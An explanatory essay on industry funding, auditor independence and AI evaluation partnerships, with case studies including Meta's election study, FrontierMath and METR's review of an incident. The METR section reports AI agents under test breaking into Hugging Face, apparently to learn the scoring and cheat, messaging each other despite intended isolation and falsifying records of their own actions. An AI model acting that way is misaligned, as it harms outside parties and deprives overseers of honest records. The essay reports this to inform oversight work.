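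Companies have become more involved in natural language processing (NLP), the field behind today's chatbots, since the 2010s. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) sorted 58,687 NLP papers by their authors' employers. Almost 28% of the papers had at least one author from a company, and in 2024 the share was above a third. Fewer than 3% came from companies alone, so most papers with company authors were collaborations. Counting employers misses grants, consulting and shares, and it doesn't measure whether company ties changed the findings. Bosten and Kleinberg also note that the association behind the field's main conferences did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest.

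In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) looked for industry ties that, unlike a stated employer, readers can't see. They checked the authors of 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals against public records. They counted an author as having a tie if he or she had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them, or collaborated with their employees within the three to five years that the journals' rules cover.

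By that definition, 49% of the papers had a tie, but a reader could find one in the text of only 20%. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Editors with ties handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor, and the published articles disclosed none of those editors' ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that for 80% of the papers, at least one author, editor or reviewer had a tie.

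The 80% is the least reliable of these figures, because it depends on the assumption that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who agreed to be named. The count of ties is probably too low, because when the researchers compared editors' CVs with public records, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors. But the definition of a tie is broad. Someone who once wrote a paper with a Google employee counts as tied when writing about Facebook, though this does not show that Google influenced the work.

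Industry ties are common, and some of the researchers have them too. Two belong to a University of Washington centre and disclose that it has received money and computing credits from Microsoft.

### What companies study and what they leave out

If companies influence a field mainly by choosing whom to fund, the effect should show up in which topics researchers study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the social media papers into five groups. Industry ties were unusually common in research on misinformation sharing, which often studies why people pass on false headlines. They were unusually rare in research on how the platforms work, which is more likely to find fault with the product.

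The researchers acknowledge that this is a correlation. Companies may have drawn academics towards studying users' mistakes, or may have funded people who were already interested in them. The difference matters little to someone relying on the research as a whole, but it matters to a university deciding whether to take the money, because only in the first case would the money change what its researchers do.

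Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for AI in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five leading companies or six American universities, and used an AI model to pick out 1,178 about safety and reliability. They then searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risks that arise once people are using a product. In the table, a paper with authors from several institutions counts as a fraction of a paper for each one.

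| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Flattery, persuasion and addictive design | 16 | 6 |
| Invented facts and other errors | 28 | 24 |

Universities published 2.3 times as many papers as companies overall, but more than six times as many on misinformation. Errors were the exception, since companies gave them a larger share of their attention than universities did. A chatbot that makes things up is less useful to paying customers, so companies may have a commercial reason to study errors. Neither group's papers on behaviour dealt with addiction or users forming relationships with chatbots.

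Together, high-risk uses made up 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. This small gap suggests that company incentives are only part of the problem. Strauss and colleagues say academics lack the records of real use needed to study these risks. Companies have the records but may not want to publicize what is in them. Companies devoted a slightly larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than universities did (16% against 12%), but concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them before release.

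Strauss and colleagues blame the research gaps on commercial pressure and a preoccupation with catastrophic risks, but counting papers can't separate these causes or detect work that companies do privately. A more recent paper, *Brainrot* (2026), suggests that some of the gaps remain. It reviews the safety topics that AI companies and technical conferences prioritise, and argues that they overlook addiction and deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising. It notes that companies generally treat users' engagement as a good thing. A company that measures success by how much people use its chatbot has a reason not to study overuse.

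### Who pays the auditor

Nobody has randomly assigned company funding to AI safety researchers to test whether it changes their findings, but a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat ran a similar test with pollution auditors.

From 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had to hire an outside audit firm, which measured their pollution over three visits a year and reported to the state regulator. Audit teams had to be qualified and renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. An auditor who filed false readings could lose their certification. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, often less than it cost to take the readings, so some auditors were evidently not taking them.

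In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to try another system. They randomly moved about half of 473 plants to it for two years.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it agreed with the auditor | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
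| Who checked the readings | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% of them unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 52,500 rupees for the most accurate half of auditors and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter |

For comparison, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some plants under the usual system. At those plants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would look plausible. For particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, when 59% actually did, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues.

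Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant or cutting off its electricity, for plants far over the limit, so an accurate report put these plants at the greatest risk.

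This experiment is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the studies of research funding, because plants were assigned to the old or new system at random and a second measurement checked the auditors' reports. It doesn't show which part of the new system worked, because Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment, a higher fee and rechecks together, then added the bonus a year later. They found some evidence that the bonus itself helped, but it came from comparing the two years, not from a separate experiment.

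The parts of the reform may well depend on one another. Auditors could collect a higher fee and still invent readings if nobody checked them. Even with rechecks, an auditor would gain from a reputation for leniency if plants still chose their auditors. A randomly assigned auditor can't do the job properly if the fee doesn't cover the work. A government that copied only the central fund would have no good reason to expect an 80% drop in false reports.

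J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the state later put key components of the system into practice throughout Gujarat. Duflo directs J-PAL, a research centre at MIT.

### From factories to AI companies

The auditors promised under the White House accord will work for companies that choose and pay them, as Gujarat's auditors did before the experiment. The share of false findings may be lower than Gujarat's 29%, because AI auditors have reputations to protect among researchers, and a company with a famous name may worry more about a scandal than a textile plant does. But Gujarat's auditors reported false findings even though they were certified, worked under rotation rules and could be struck off.

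The engineering colleges' work suggests a role that universities don't usually have in AI partnerships. The colleges repeated a random sample of readings, but did not design the audits or add their names to the results. The rules barred them from auditing these plants themselves, so they had no clients among the plants to lose. A university could repeat a random fifth of an AI auditor's tests on the same terms, if it had the same access to the model as the auditor.

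Some parts would be harder to copy for AI. Two competent teams measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two teams testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack may get different results because one is better at drawing out the model's abilities, so a disagreement wouldn't necessarily mean that anyone had lied. There are only a handful of frontier companies, so an auditor assigned to one at random this year would still have reason to stay on good terms with the others. The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator with the power to punish. CAISI and AISI don't have that power, so more truthful AI audits might leave outsiders better informed without changing what companies do.

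### Levels of assurance

Audits also differ in how much they can reveal. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by Miles Brundage and more than 40 co-authors, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) so that readers can tell a quick check from a thorough one.

| Level | How the auditors work | What they could still miss | Independence rules | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks, relying heavily on what the company tells them | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | Standard disclosure of conflicts of interest | $300,000 to $600,000 |
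| AAL-2 | Months, relying mainly on evidence they gather themselves | Sophisticated fraud; secret training runs | Waiting periods between jobs, income from several sources, published terms | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years of continuous access to all the company's activities | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Money must come from someone other than the company; an oversight body can inspect the audit | Several million dollars a year |
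| AAL-4 | Several separate teams, surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | Entirely new ways of evading detection | Teams chosen independently; government probably involved | Several million dollars a year |

The best current practice reaches AAL-1. Brundage and his co-authors recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible, but might be in 2027 if serious investment begins soon.

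Readers can use the levels to interpret an announcement. An AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The report could be true of a dangerous model if the auditor lacked the time or skill to bring out the ability. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat the company's own tests and check that it had followed its release rules. This should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but the auditor would still assume that the company wasn't actively lying.

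The order of the independence rules is harder to defend, because payment from another source becomes compulsory only at AAL-3. Companies could keep paying their auditors at both of the levels recommended for now. A central fund to pay auditors needs no new technology, though continuous monitoring of every training run may. Gujarat's fund cost little more than a realistic price for the audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* does call for urgent work on other ways to pay, and for standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation. This body would be modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, and it would serve some of the purpose of Gujarat's rechecks if it repeated tests as well as reading reports.

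Several co-authors work at organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research. These organisations would probably gain business if governments or customers began to demand audits. This is a reason to want other people to set the final rules, but it doesn't make the scheme wrong.

Governments could also do some of the auditing. In 2024, Merlin Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes from other industries to decide who should audit advanced AI. They recommended that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that need deep access to a model, because these involve sensitive information and high stakes. Private auditors under public supervision could check a company's management and security, and run tests that need only ordinary access. In a large jurisdiction, the public bodies might need hundreds of staff, as in nuclear safety. The most important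 tests would then no longer depend on auditors paid by the company being tested, but the public bodies could still face regulatory capture or political pressure.

### The case for independent certification

Audit reports are usually too long and technical for customers. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue that AI needs independent certificates that buyers, investors and regulators can compare at a glance.

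Their argument starts from the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers of used cars can't tell good ones from bad ones and will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars have little reason to sell. Similarly, an AI company that spends heavily on safety can't charge more for it if customers can't distinguish its claims from a careless rival's. Investors have similar trouble. In a 2026 survey of 56 venture capital practitioners, 73% agreed that companies with better practices would probably do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

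Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that publishing more information doesn't solve this, because a company that describes its model's weaknesses gives material to competitors and to people who may sue it, while a company that keeps quiet avoids these risks. A certificate based on facts that an outsider had checked could reward the honest company.

They also want certifiers to look at outcomes. Most current tests measure a model's answers before release. A medical chatbot could score well on them and still lead patients to delay seeing a doctor, and nobody would find out without following patients who use it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues would go further and require evidence that a system used in high-stakes settings does some good. This would fill some of the gaps that Strauss and colleagues found, but certifiers would then depend on the usage records that companies are least willing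 to share.

The proposal also mostly shifts the lemons problem to the certifiers, because customers then have to tell good certifiers from bad ones. In the experiments on certificates and audits, people weren't very good at this. Gujarat's audit teams had official certificates, but it took changes in who chose them, who paid them and who checked their work to make their reports more accurate. An AI certificate would need similar rules.

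### What strict separation would cost

Abdalla and Abdalla favour sequestration, public health researchers' term for ending or severely cutting back relationships between researchers and industry instead of just disclosing them. This would remove the conflict of interest, but the objection is that it would also remove much of what makes the research possible.

According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, serious auditors may need a model's weights, versions of it without safeguards, incident reports, meeting minutes and staff interviews. An auditor who doesn't work with the company gets none of these. Strauss and colleagues, who are wary of company influence, say that without legal protection for outside access, research on deployed AI will have to rely on public-private partnerships.

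Separation could also exclude many of the most experienced people. In the social media study, authors with six or more papers in the leading journals almost always had a tie to a platform, so journals that barred anyone with a tie from reviewing papers would lose much of their expertise. But only 21% of all the authors had a detectable tie, and the 10% with the most support accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. Plenty of researchers have no ties, though fewer of them are famous, and funders could help more of them become experts.

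The Gujarat experiment suggests that independence and access needn't conflict as much as this argument implies. The new auditors went into the same plants and took the same kinds of readings as the old ones, but the plants no longer chose or paid them, and engineering colleges rechecked some of their readings. An AI auditor could work inside a company for months, talk to its engineers every day and be paid from a fund the company doesn't control. Daily contact might still make the auditor sympathetic to the company, but the auditor wouldn't lose a client for writing an unfavourable report.

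Gujarat's plants couldn't refuse an audit, because the law required one and the regulator could shut plants that didn't comply. But an American AI company that dislikes its assigned auditor can withhold access. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors should then draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do when a client won't produce its records. That would put some pressure on a company that wanted a good report, but none on one that was content to have no report.

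## Cases in which partnerships were put to the test

Most partnership contracts stay private, so outsiders seldom learn whether a partner could have restrained the company. In a few cases, a participant or critic has made enough of the terms public for others to judge. These cases show what people objected to once they knew the terms.

### Meta's study of the 2020 US election

Before the 2020 US election, Facebook (now Meta) agreed to work with outside academics on a study of its platforms' effects on politics. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academics and chose 15 others, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the research design, the interpretation of the results and how the papers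 presented them.

Facebook (2020) announced further safeguards. The researchers would register their plans and hypotheses in advance, publish in journals that anyone can read, and get participants' explicit consent. Facebook planned to release the data with identifying details removed. It also invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to observe the work and comment on it publicly.

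Wagner spent more than 500 hours in meetings of the Meta 2020 US election research partnership and did 41 interviews. When *Science* and *Nature* published the first four papers in July 2023, he called the research rigorous and trustworthy. But he said the partnership should not be a model for others, because the academics had "independence by permission". Hendrix (2023) interviewed him about what he meant in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

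Meta could refuse anything that threatened users' privacy or broke its legal agreements. The academics could ask people to stop using Facebook for a while, or show them posts in chronological order instead of the order chosen by the algorithm, but Meta wouldn't let them invent new features. The study could therefore show what happened without an existing feature, but not whether a better design would have made people less polarised.

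The academics never had the raw data on their own computers. They checked Meta's code and watched its researchers run analyses on a shared screen. Meta refused one team's request for data on who follows whom. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data, then explained that another paper in the project had a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer what they knew. If so, the academics had to know what to ask for to get the right data.

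Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they expected to show the smallest effects. This made practical sense because experiments are quicker to analyse than studies that combine several kinds of data. But the first headlines suggested that Facebook had little to do with polarisation when only some of the 17 planned papers had been published.

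Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the papers added to research finding "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. *Science* objected to his interpretation, and Wagner, the observer Meta had invited, agreed with the journal. The academics had persuaded Meta not to release Clegg's statement before the papers, but they couldn't control its content. Meta also said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout", but Wagner disputed this.

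Another dispute began in 2024 over one of the first papers, which had compared Facebook's usual feed with a chronological one. People with the chronological feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources, which made it seem that the usual algorithm protected users from such content. In a letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and his colleagues pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to the algorithm around the election, partway through the experiment. They estimated that these changes cut the share of misinformation in users' feeds by about a quarter.

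If they are right, the experiment compared the chronological feed with a version of the normal feed that had fewer false claims than usual. Meta had an obvious reason to limit false claims during an election, so the changes aren't evidence that it meant to influence the study. But the academics had control only over the research design, not over the product they were studying.

Registering a study in advance can't prevent this or reveal what a company did before the partnership began. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that companies can try out designs in private, so a publicly registered design may already be one that tends to give the answer they want.

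None of this proves that Meta distorted a result. Wagner saw Meta's researchers argue with the academics about methods, and the academics made the final choice. The academics also ran experiments that would have been impossible without Meta. Refusing Meta's money made them more independent, but this would be hard to copy elsewhere because they needed their universities' resources to hire research assistants and a public relations firm.

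### Access Now and the Partnership on AI

Joining a partnership doesn't guarantee influence over it. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to discuss AI's effects and develop good practices. Universities and campaign groups also joined, and non-profit organisations came to outnumber companies, but the companies did not have to follow the partnership's recommendations.

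Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. In its resignation letter, the group said that civil society's role in the partnership was shrinking, and that it had not found that membership changed companies' attitudes or led them to consult campaigners regularly. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, a technology some member companies had sold.

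Access Now had seen the partnership from the inside, so its departure is better evidence than an outsider's criticism. But a campaign group may please its supporters by breaking with large companies, and most other members stayed. The partnership had been willing to criticise some uses of AI, as in a 2019 report that found serious faults in the software American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The founding companies had little to lose from that finding, however, so it doesn't show that the partnership could have opposed them on facial recognition.

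### FrontierMath and OpenAI

In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. OpenAI had paid for it, but the public learned this only in December, around the time OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the score, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved, which it asked for before announcing the benchmark and got shortly before OpenAI announced o3.

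Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know who was paying. In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, someone who had worked on the project complained that contributors had expected the questions and answers to stay private. Epoch admitted that its contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Its associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said it "should have pushed harder" to be open from the start, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

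Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but the agreement was only verbal. A company can also benefit from a test without training on it, for example by trying several versions of a model on the problems and announcing the best score. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this, but outsiders could not rule it out.

To address this, Epoch planned to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI, although OpenAI would still get the questions. Epoch was still finalising this set when it published its clarification. A set this small can reveal only a large unfair advantage. A model that can solve 25% of such problems would, by chance, usually score between about 13% and 37% on 50 of them. Scoring 10% on the withheld 50 and 25% on the other 250 would therefore be reason for suspicion, but scoring 20% on the 50 would be little evidence either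 way.

Epoch promised that in future it would disclose sponsorship and data access from the start, and OpenAI later commissioned harder problems from it. In April 2025, Epoch tested the public release of o3 and reported that it solved about 10% of the problems. This was awkward for OpenAI, but it didn't prove that the 25% OpenAI had announced earlier was false. That score was for an earlier version of the model with more computing power, and Epoch used a different selection of problems.

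By publishing the low score, Epoch showed that it could release an unwelcome result about its sponsor. If the mathematicians and the public had known about OpenAI's role from the start, there might have been little to argue about except the size of the secret set.

### METR and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit evaluator, to investigate how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their findings and the terms they worked under in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR. Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another non-profit, and was on contract to METR.

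The three spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services for free. OpenAI chose seven questions for them to answer and limited the period under review. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the company's plans to prevent another attack.

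OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. In return, METR could describe the terms in public and say whether OpenAI had cut anything important without an agreed explanation. METR said that OpenAI had not. The company allowed 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report contained more than 100.

The findings were still embarrassing for OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that it had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Agents had also found ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained successful but small-scale falsifications. OpenAI published its own account the same day and acknowledged that it had not known its agents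 were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions about the data. On the last visit, the investigators discovered that they had mistaken an agent's name, which appeared throughout the agents' messages, for a phase of a project. Under the original plan, they might have published this mistake.

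In a footnote about METR's incentives, Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their main conclusions.

LessWrong readers disagreed about how useful the report was in the discussion under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. One commenter said nobody should call it independent, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse future access. The same person praised the investigators and criticized only OpenAI. Another objected that the team was too small and the scope too narrow. A member of the forum's staff agreed that the report was limited but thought it much better than having only the company's account.

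Commenters also worried about the investigators' use of AI. The investigators had far too many records to read themselves, so they gave much of the work to AI, mostly to a model that had played a small part in the incident. In one case, the AI left out that an agent's behaviour had been plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators caught this error, but they describe the AI as often unreliable, and they could have missed others.

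The reception shows that a technically informed audience can trust a partner and still distrust the arrangement. It doesn't show what the wider public thought, and readers can't tell from METR's report whether the incidents outside its scope were worse.

### How independent evaluators are

METR's position is typical of the small AI evaluation industry. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026) reported that evaluators had no common rules for working with AI companies or deciding what to include in their reports. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power."

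Companies can control how much time evaluators get. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI on five working days to evaluate the Astra model before its release but received only four, and narrowed its assessment to fit. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. These details are public only because evaluators are asked, under the same standard, to disclose the conditions they worked under.

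Evaluators can also have personal and commercial ties to the companies. METR has disclosed that it shares a building with some AI company staff, that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees, and that free access to models encourages a "cordial relationship". Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, although Accenture also works with Anthropic to promote its products to businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned this possible conflict of interest.

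Such ties are hard to avoid because so few people are qualified to do the work. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been concerned about AI. An evaluator with no financial interest in a company can therefore still lack credibility with people who distrust its motives.

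A few weeks later, Anthropic set out its own requirements in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The update says evaluators need expertise and independence, so they can't own shares in the company they assess. It also says Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help criminals or competitors, so evaluators will see that information and publish their conclusions. The company had begun to give a METR team the same kind of access as its own employees, and METR would publish its risk assessments. Accenture remained on the list of evaluators.

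### The November 2026 statement against Anthropic

A month later, just before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". At least 80 prominent people had signed it, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They included Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the physicist Max Tegmark. Some signers want AI development to slow down and others want it to speed up.

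By then Anthropic had worked with CAISI, AISI and several other outside evaluators. These partnerships did not prevent the statement, but the signers mainly complained about things the partners did not check.

The statement accused Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also said the company had undercut its safety pledges and lobbied for rules that served its interests. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* explains that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures were inadequate. The Center for AI Safety also alleged that the company had tried to weaken proposed laws in California and New York.

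All of these complaints could be true even if an evaluator found that every Anthropic model poses little immediate risk. The Brazilian magazine Exame makes a similar distinction in *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), noting that the statement criticises the company's conduct and is not a technical test of its models. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, argued that a company can't convincingly present itself as safe while weakening its earlier commitments.

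Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had answered similar criticism in October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi, summarises his reply, which listed decisions such as delaying the Mythos model, aggressively filtering out dangerous biological information, supporting a California safety law and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Zvi, who often criticises Anthropic, agrees that it gave up a lot by making these decisions. Such sacrifices are better evidence of a company's intentions than promises are, but they don't settle whether Anthropic should be racing to build self-improving AI.

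The statement doesn't show that partnerships fail to make companies credible. Nobody knows how many people would have signed if Anthropic had had no partners, and the signers chose themselves, so they aren't a representative sample of researchers or the public. Some may also have had competing interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, and Hendrycks has advised xAI. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, also signed. Anthropic had named Hugging Face in October as a possible evaluator, and if the two companies do work together, Wolf's signature will make it harder to dismiss Hugging Face as too friendly to Anthropic.

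### Disclosure, publication and unfavourable findings

The Meta, FrontierMath and METR cases are the easiest to compare because in each, outsiders worked on a particular project and the main terms are known.

| | Meta's election study | FrontierMath | METR's investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the public know the company's role when the first results came out? | Yes | No, only about a month after the benchmark's launch | Yes, in detail |
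| What could the company keep from the public? | Anything it considered a privacy or legal problem | Its own involvement, and the problems | Any non-public information |
| Did the outsiders publish anything unfavourable? | Yes, the observer's verdict on the partnership | Yes, a much lower score for o3, after the dispute | Yes, the scale of the attack and the falsified records |
| Whom did critics mainly blame? | Meta | Epoch AI and OpenAI | OpenAI |

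Disclosure seems to have protected the partners more than the companies. Wagner trusted the academics' papers, and METR's harshest critic said its staff had done a great job, although both critics objected to the company's control. The partner's honesty came into question only in the FrontierMath case. Epoch's contract gave it more freedom to publish results than METR had, but Epoch had kept quiet about who paid.

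Publishing unfavourable findings was not enough to make a partnership credible to everyone. METR published several, but some readers still refused to call its work independent because they couldn't know what lay outside the questions OpenAI had allowed. Meta's academics had stronger rights over their papers, but the company still decided what data they could use and which changes to its platforms they could test. In both cases, the right to publish applied only to the evidence the company let the outsiders gather.
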